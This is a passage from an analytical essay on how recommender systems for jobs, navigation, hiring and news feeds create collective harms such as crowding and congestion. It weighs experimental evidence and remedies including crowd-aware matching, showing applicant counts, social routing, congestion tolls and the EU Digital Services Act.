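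Job advice blurs the distinction further, because the proxy error and the congestion are partly the same process. The Danish website recommended occupations where similar people had found work, using past success as a proxy for the chance of a job today. That proxy becomes less accurate when many people follow the same recommendation. A forecast that accounted for the other applicants could be accurate again, but it would reduce only the harm from misinformed applications, since it would not create more vacancies.

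### Crossing the objective with the adoption rate

When several causes may contribute, a two-by-two experiment can separate them. For the news app, researchers would randomly assign towns to low or high adoption and, separately, to ranking by clicks or by readers' considered judgement. The invented scores below show app users' satisfaction with their local news, relative to satisfaction in towns without the app.

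| | 10% adoption | 90% adoption | Effect of higher adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by clicks | −2 | −10 | −8 |
| Ranking by considered judgement | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Effect of the better objective | +6 | +10 | +4 |

The best and worst cells differ by 14 points. Six of these come from the wrong objective at low adoption, where users barely affect one another. Another four appear at high adoption even with the right objective, perhaps because the local newspaper loses readers and cuts its reporting. The last four are the interaction, the figure in the bottom right corner:

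(0 − 4) − (−10 − (−2)) = 4.

They arise only when the wrong objective and high adoption coincide, as they would if publishers started writing for clicks.

If the proxy were the only problem, the better objective would help equally at both adoption rates, and adoption would make no difference. If congestion were the only problem, higher adoption would worsen outcomes equally under both objectives, and the choice of objective would make no difference. An interaction between adoption and objective would show that the two causes depend on each other, but not how. Optimizing for considered judgement might also send readers to a wider range of sources and so do less damage to the local newspaper. To find out how the causes interact, researchers would have to record what publishers wrote and which newspapers survived.

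With equal numbers of towns in the four cells, the interaction's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is twice that of either average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as an average effect therefore takes about four times as many towns. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If higher adoption doubles a ten-minute trip under one objective and a twenty-minute trip under the other, there is an interaction in minutes but none in percentages.

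Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a deployed recommender. Traffic simulations come closest. In Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations, routes that saved fuel for each car lost some of their benefit at high adoption. *Balancing Mobility Efficiency and Environmental Exposure During Mega Events* (2026) simulates coordinated routing and reports that total vehicle travel time fell by 9.94 percent as compliance rose from zero to 100 percent, with most of the reduction reached by 75 percent compliance. The contrast suggests that coordination changes the effect of adoption, but the studies used different settings and measured different outcomes, so their results cannot be combined as if they came from one experiment.

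An experiment of this kind should report outcomes for followers and everyone else separately, because a combined average would hide any difference between them. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) simulates self-driving cars that give some weight to the delay they cause. In its simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, a moderately high weight helped human drivers relative to the average but left the self-driving cars worse off.

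### Which tests researchers have run

| Case | Closest tests so far | Most useful missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Job advice | A field trial that varied adoption | Better recommendations at several adoption rates |
| Navigation | Simulations that varied adoption, and a field trial that changed the objective | Varying adoption on real roads |
| Hiring | Theory and simulations of shared and separate models | Assigning shared or separate models to employers at random, then measuring how well their hires perform |
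| Shared knowledge | Comparisons of places with more and less access to ChatGPT | Varying access across communities for years and measuring their decisions |
| Feeds | Experiments on individual users, and a simulated feed based on stated wishes | The two-by-two experiment in whole communities |

The evidence of congestion is strongest for job advice. The rule for choosing the Danish recommendations stayed fixed during the trial, so retraining cannot explain why the benefit disappeared. A learned goal is also implausible, because the website counted past moves instead of searching for a plan. Poor matches may have limited the benefit everywhere, but they would not by themselves make it shrink as more people got advice. The trial supports the view that interaction among job seekers removed the benefit, but not that it left them worse off than if no one had received advice.

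Pappalardo and colleagues found no controlled field study of navigation in their 2024 review. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes one that Google has since run, a six-month switchback experiment in ten US cities. On alternate days, Google Maps steered trips away from about 100 congested road segments in each city, toward routes with similar travel times. Fewer than 2 percent of trips got different recommendations. Speeds rose by about 2 percent on the targeted segments and 0.35 percent across all affected segments, so drivers who did not use the app could benefit too.

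This is field evidence that routing each trip separately leaves an avoidable loss. Because the baseline is coordinated routing, the experiment cannot show whether Google Maps makes traffic better or worse than having no app. It also kept adoption fixed and changed few trips, so it does not show how large the loss could be.

Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations of light traffic help separate the causes. Cars on nearly empty roads rarely delay each other, so these runs resemble serving a single user. Emissions fell almost in a straight line as adoption rose, by 2 to 5 percent in Florence and 7 to 11 percent in Milan at full adoption. Florence lost part of its saving at high adoption only in heavy traffic, as congestion would predict. But Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom's fastest routes raised emissions in Rome by 1.1 to 2.4 percent even in light traffic. Some of the increase in Rome probably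 comes from the routes themselves, since at least two of those services optimise for time, not fuel. Congestion more likely explains most of the increase with Bing Maps in heavy traffic, which was 9.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent in light traffic.

In hiring, the pymetrics records show repeated rejection, but they do not show whether the rejections reflect a shared error or a correct shared judgement. The models may also use the wrong proxy, since they select people who resemble current employees, and an employer may want people who do the job better than its current staff. Training the models on later job performance would test this, although employers observe performance only for the people they hire. The hiring theorem therefore describes a possible loss to employers that researchers have not yet measured.

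For shared knowledge, the Stack Overflow study comes closest to varying adoption, because it used regional differences in access to ChatGPT. But it counted questions and did not measure the quality of people's decisions. A stronger test would vary the share of workers with AI access across separate organisations, each with its own internal help forum. If shared knowledge were shrinking, workers without AI would eventually make worse decisions in organisations where most of their colleagues had it. The trial would have to run for years to outlast the early gains the model predicts.

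The tests on feeds point to different causes for different losses. Users' judgements of individual tweets are evidence of a proxy error in how Twitter selects political posts. Students' willingness to pay for everyone to leave TikTok is evidence of a loss from interaction, but that experiment varied who used the platform without changing the ranking. Nobody has yet ranked a whole community's feeds by considered judgement and observed what its members then post, so how much of any collective loss comes from ranking is unknown.

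## Remedies and their costs to individual users

When users' choices make one another worse off, fixing the problem may require some users to take a slower road or apply for a less attractive job. Remedies differ in which users do this and in whether those users would still follow the advice.

### What a better forecast can and cannot fix

Suppose Ann and Ben are looking for work, and a bakery and a café each have one vacancy. The bakery has a 60 percent chance of finding each of them suitable, and picks at random if both are. The café has a 50 percent chance of finding Ann suitable and a 20 percent chance of finding Ben suitable. A recommender that ranks vacancies separately for each person sends both to the bakery. Each then has a 42 percent chance of a job, so they get 0.84 jobs between them on average. If Ann went to the café and Ben to the bakery, they would average 1.1.

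A better forecast solves this problem. If the recommender accounted for Ben's application, it would show Ann a 42 percent chance at the bakery and a 50 percent chance at the café, and she would choose the café for her own sake.

If Ann's chance at the café is only 35 percent, sending her there still raises the total from 0.84 jobs to 0.95, but it lowers her own chance from 42 percent to 35. Even with a perfect forecast, she would do better to try the bakery, so any further gain for the group requires lowering her chance of a job. The commuters in the narrow lane are in the same position.

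### Spreading job seekers across firms

Many job recommenders do not account for other applicants. The one in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) ranks vacancies independently for each job seeker, and the paper acknowledges that this may send several people to the same vacancy. In *Designing labor market recommender systems*, Naya, Bied and colleagues (2021) found that a predictive algorithm tended to increase such crowding, which greatly reduced its performance. They eased the problem with optimal transport, a mathematical method that matches two groups to maximize total value while limiting how many people each option receives. In *ReCon*, Mashayekhi and Lijffijt (2023) combined this method with an ordinary recommender. On two sets of job-market data, the combination spread vacancies more evenly while still recommending jobs that suited people. Both teams tested their methods on data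 and did not observe whether more people found work.

The French public employment service runs a website, La Bonne Boîte, that lists firms likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised a job. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) built a recommender that uses the site's hiring forecasts. For each local area, their model set the probability of recommending each firm to each job seeker to maximise the expected number of hires. It favoured firms with strong hiring forecasts and gave less weight to jobs far from a person's own occupation. It also assumed that a firm's hiring grows more slowly than its applications, which kept it from sending everyone to the same few firms.

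In November and December 2019, the researchers sent more than 2.4 million emails with these recommendations to 533,557 randomly chosen job seekers. Another 266,740 got no emails. The table shows who found work in the next four months, before the first Covid-19 lockdown.

| | Share without emails | Effect of the emails (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any job | 19% | +0.08 |
| Long-term contract | 4% | −0.07 |
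| Short-term contract | 15% | +0.14 |

The first two effects could easily be chance. The third is an increase of about 1 percent in the rate of finding short-term work. If the emails had no effect, a difference that large would still turn up about one time in eleven.

The recommendations were good, but job seekers seldom acted on them. About one in 143 applications to recommended firms led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 for applications spread across all the firms on the site. Job seekers applied to 7.3 percent of the firms recommended to them, and Behaghel and colleagues estimate that they would have applied to 6.2 percent without the recommendations.

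The people with the most reason to complain were those the model directed towards a neighbouring occupation. Their applications succeeded about a third less often than applications within people's own occupations, although that gap could be due to chance. The advice may still have been good, because the model mostly redirected people whose own occupation had few openings. They were about as willing to follow the advice as everyone else.

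The trial also varied crowding directly. Some firms appeared in the emails of about 41 job seekers on average, and others in the emails of about 85. Applications succeeded 0.77 percent of the time at the first group of firms and 0.66 percent at the second. This fits the assumption about crowding, but the size of the drop is hard to believe. The extra emails raised applications per firm by only about 4 percent, so a 13 percent fall in the success rate would mean that firms hired fewer people because more applied. Chance probably explains part of the drop. The trial had no group that received ordinary recommendations, so it cannot show how much the allowance for crowding helped.

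### Showing people the crowd

A platform can also leave its recommendations alone and tell users how many others are interested. Ann could then work out that the café is the better choice. But people may read a large number of applicants as a sign of a good job and join the crowd.

*Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search* (Bhole, Fradkin and Horton, 2021) tested this in three experiments on Facebook's job board, covering millions of job seekers between March and August 2019. Randomly chosen users saw the number of previous applicants beside some or all vacancies. Applications to vacancies with fewer than five applicants rose by 3.8 percent, and applications to those with many applicants fell. The published version, *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026), added a survey experiment and concluded that job seekers would rather avoid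 competition than treat popularity as a sign of quality.

This remedy does not worsen anyone's recommendations, and people follow the information because it helps them. However, applicants to vacancies with fewer applicants are worse off because they now face more rivals. Bhole and colleagues call the effect on the welfare of job seekers as a group ambiguous. Employers were very slightly more likely to view the redirected applications, but the experiments were too small to detect a similar change in interviews. Total applications also rose by less than 1 percent, and each extra application reduces other people's chances. The experiments randomised individual users, so they could not measure what happens when everyone in a market sees the information.

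It also matters when people see the number of applicants. In an earlier experiment on LinkedIn, users had to open a vacancy to see how many people had started an application. Applications rose by 3.7 percent but did not shift toward less crowded jobs. On Facebook, users could compare the numbers while scanning the list of vacancies.

Telling users how crowded an option is helps only those who would then choose differently. The Danish job seekers might have chosen differently, but the commuters would still take the lane.

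### Hiring from a shared ranking

Employers who share a screening algorithm can end up competing for the same applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models firms that all see the same score for each applicant, equal to the true probability that the applicant will pass an interview. Because the scores are accurate, any loss comes from how the firms use them.

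Suppose two firms can each interview 200 of the same 1,000 applicants. Each applicant's score is their chance of passing an interview, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Anyone who would pass at one firm would also pass at the other, and applicants with two offers choose at random. If both firms interview the top 200, about 180 pass, and each firm hires about 90. If one firm interviews the next 200 instead, it hires about 140 and its rival hires about 180.

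The second firm's list is worse, since its candidates pass 70 percent of the time instead of 90, but the firm still prefers it. An interview with a top candidate would produce a hire only 45 percent of the time, because half of those who pass would go to the rival. Neither firm can gain by changing its list, so this is an equilibrium and needs no enforcement. If both firms instead worked down from the top, each would have to interview 400 people for them to make 320 hires in total.

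| Interviews per firm | Hires if both take the top scorers | Hires in equilibrium | Hires under a central planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 320 | 320 |
| 350 | 289 | 406 | 455 |

With 350 interviews each, what is best for each firm differs slightly from what is best for the group. A planner would have the firms interview 700 different people, down to a score of 0.30. But a firm would rather compete for a near-certain candidate, with an even chance of winning, than interview someone with a 30 percent chance of passing. In the equilibrium shown, both firms interview everyone above about 0.87, and neither interviews anyone below 0.43. The 133 people between 0.30 and 0.43 lose the one interview they would have had under the planner. In Baek and colleagues' numerical tests, the planner's advantage stayed below 15 percent, while the gain from avoiding rivals could be very large. With many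 firms and few interviews each, that gain approaches a factor equal to the number of firms.

The remedy depends on each firm knowing which candidates its rivals will interview. A firm would need hundreds of observations to learn this from its own hiring records, so Baek and colleagues argue that the platform has to show how many firms are pursuing each candidate. Their model treats every hire as equally valuable, but a firm that wants the best person, not just someone who passes, would lose more by choosing from further down the list.

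### Slightly longer trips for some drivers

The best arrangement of road traffic for travellers as a group usually requires some of them to make a detour, as van Essen (2018) explains in a doctoral thesis on social routing.

Estimates of the time saved vary widely. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* cites theoretical savings of 10 to 30 percent of total travel time. *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice*, which modelled a large real road network, puts the saving at 3.6 percent if everyone complies. Drivers may not need to be very generous. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, by Çolak, Lima and González, reports simulations in which a central router achieved significant savings by giving moderate weight to the common good.

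However, the advice works only if drivers follow it. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* notes that people may refuse a detour even when they know it serves the common good. *Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice* found that travellers in an Amsterdam trial of a route app tended to prefer their usual routes over those the app suggested.

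Google avoided most of this resistance in its ten-city experiment by asking very little of drivers. Arora and Kreidieh diverted trips by raising the "perceived cost" of congested segments in the routing program. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes an SFGate report, says that travel times fell by 0.7 percent. The effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways and speeds rose by about 4.6 percent.

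These averages do not show how the diverted drivers fared. Suppose a driver makes 25-minute trips on the affected roads, where speeds rose by 0.35 percent. That saves about 5 seconds a trip, or more than 4 minutes over fifty trips. If a diversion adds a minute to one of those trips, the driver still saves more than 3 minutes overall. But Google applied the change to every trip that would have crossed the chosen segments, so someone who lives beside a bottleneck could be diverted every time and lose a net 55 seconds a trip.

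A larger programme might also undo its own benefit. Alexandre Bayen, one of the researchers, told SFGate that if such routing worked too well, more people would start driving and the congestion would return.

### Charging for the delay

The penalty Google adds exists only inside the program, so it changes the advice but gives drivers no reason of their own to follow it. A toll also changes what drivers pay.

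In the two-road example, the 51st driver in the lane delays the other fifty by a total of 30 minutes. Suppose all the commuters value their time at $12 an hour, and the town charges $6, the value of 30 minutes, to use the lane. With 51 drivers in the lane, each spends 30.6 minutes driving and pays a toll worth another 30, for a total of 60.6. A driver who switched from the 61-minute main road would face a total of 61.2, so nobody switches. The group's total travel time is then the lowest possible.

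| Cost per driver, in minutes | Everyone in the lane, no toll | Toll, money not returned | Toll, money shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 60 | 60.6 | 45.3 |
| Main road | no drivers | 61 | 45.7 |

Until the town returns the money or spends it on something useful, the toll leaves every driver slightly worse off than the congestion did. If the town shares the revenue equally, each driver gets $3.06 back and gains more than 14 minutes. The app can now compare time plus toll and honestly recommend the better road for each driver.

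The town does not have to set the toll exactly right. With a $4 toll, 68 drivers would still use the lane and the average trip would take 47.3 minutes, which recovers most of the 14.5 minutes lost. Real drivers value time differently, though, and those with less money are more likely to end up on the slow road. Whether they gain overall depends on how the town uses the revenue.

Charging unemployed people to apply for jobs would be much harder to defend. Limiting applications can have some of the same effect, and Baek and colleagues cite a field experiment in which capping the number of applications per vacancy improved efficiency. However, people who try to apply after a vacancy reaches its cap lose the chance to be considered for it.

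### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand changes from the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, including how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as testing and adapting their recommender systems. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

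Under both articles, the duty applies to a feed that creates one of the listed risks, even if the feed predicts every click correctly. This makes the Act better suited to aggregate harm than a rule about accuracy would be. The Act also covers harms that each user suffers separately.

The list of risks is a tighter limit. It covers illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, civic debate, elections, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. It does not include longer commutes or crowded job vacancies. Google Maps is large enough to have these duties, but a regulator would have to connect a traffic jam to a listed risk, such as the health effects of exhaust fumes. Smaller hiring vendors do not have these duties.

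The European Commission has examined recommender design under the Digital Services Act mainly as a danger to individual users. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service. TikTok can reply before the Commission makes any decision. Compulsive use could harm someone even if nobody else used the app, so the case does not test whether the Act covers harms that arise only from interaction between users.

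A case against X comes closer, because it concerns the spread of content through a network. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation to how X manages the risks of its recommender, including its move to a system based on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, the company's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not ranking.

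### Consent, incentives and the collective goal

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, so the term doesn't fit a detour for the sake of other drivers, though critics often apply it to such remedies. The lack of consent is a stronger objection, which the conservative commentator Smith (2026) raised in his headline, *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. According to Slashdot, Google declined to comment on whether it had told the diverted drivers or the cities. A navigation app could label a route as "two minutes longer, eases congestion" and let drivers refuse. Some would, which might reduce the benefit, but drivers who discovered an unannounced detour might stop trusting the app.

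Operators also have little reason to offer advice that helps other people. If a navigation company serves 5 percent of the drivers on a road, about 95 percent of the time saved by its detours goes to other drivers. A company that serves most of the drivers keeps more of the benefit for its customers, but it could still lose them to a rival. It could also lose customers by making its advice deliberately less accurate, which is the better policy in some cases under a model of shared knowledge. Operators have more reason to offer information about crowding, since the Facebook users who saw it applied for more jobs. A public employment service does not depend on beating rivals, which may help explain why the French service was willing to test a recommender that prioritized total hiring.

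Someone must still decide what the group wants, as Korinek and Balwit's idea of social alignment implies. The French model maximised the number of hires, and its only detectable effect was on short-term contracts. A service aiming mainly for lasting jobs would have seen no benefit. In Atlanta, Google's change moved traffic from a central highway to roads around the edge of the region. Average speeds rose, but they do not measure any harm the extra cars do to people who live along those roads. Bayen suggests that city officials could use the method on a larger scale. Unlike a navigation company, they would at least have to answer to those residents.
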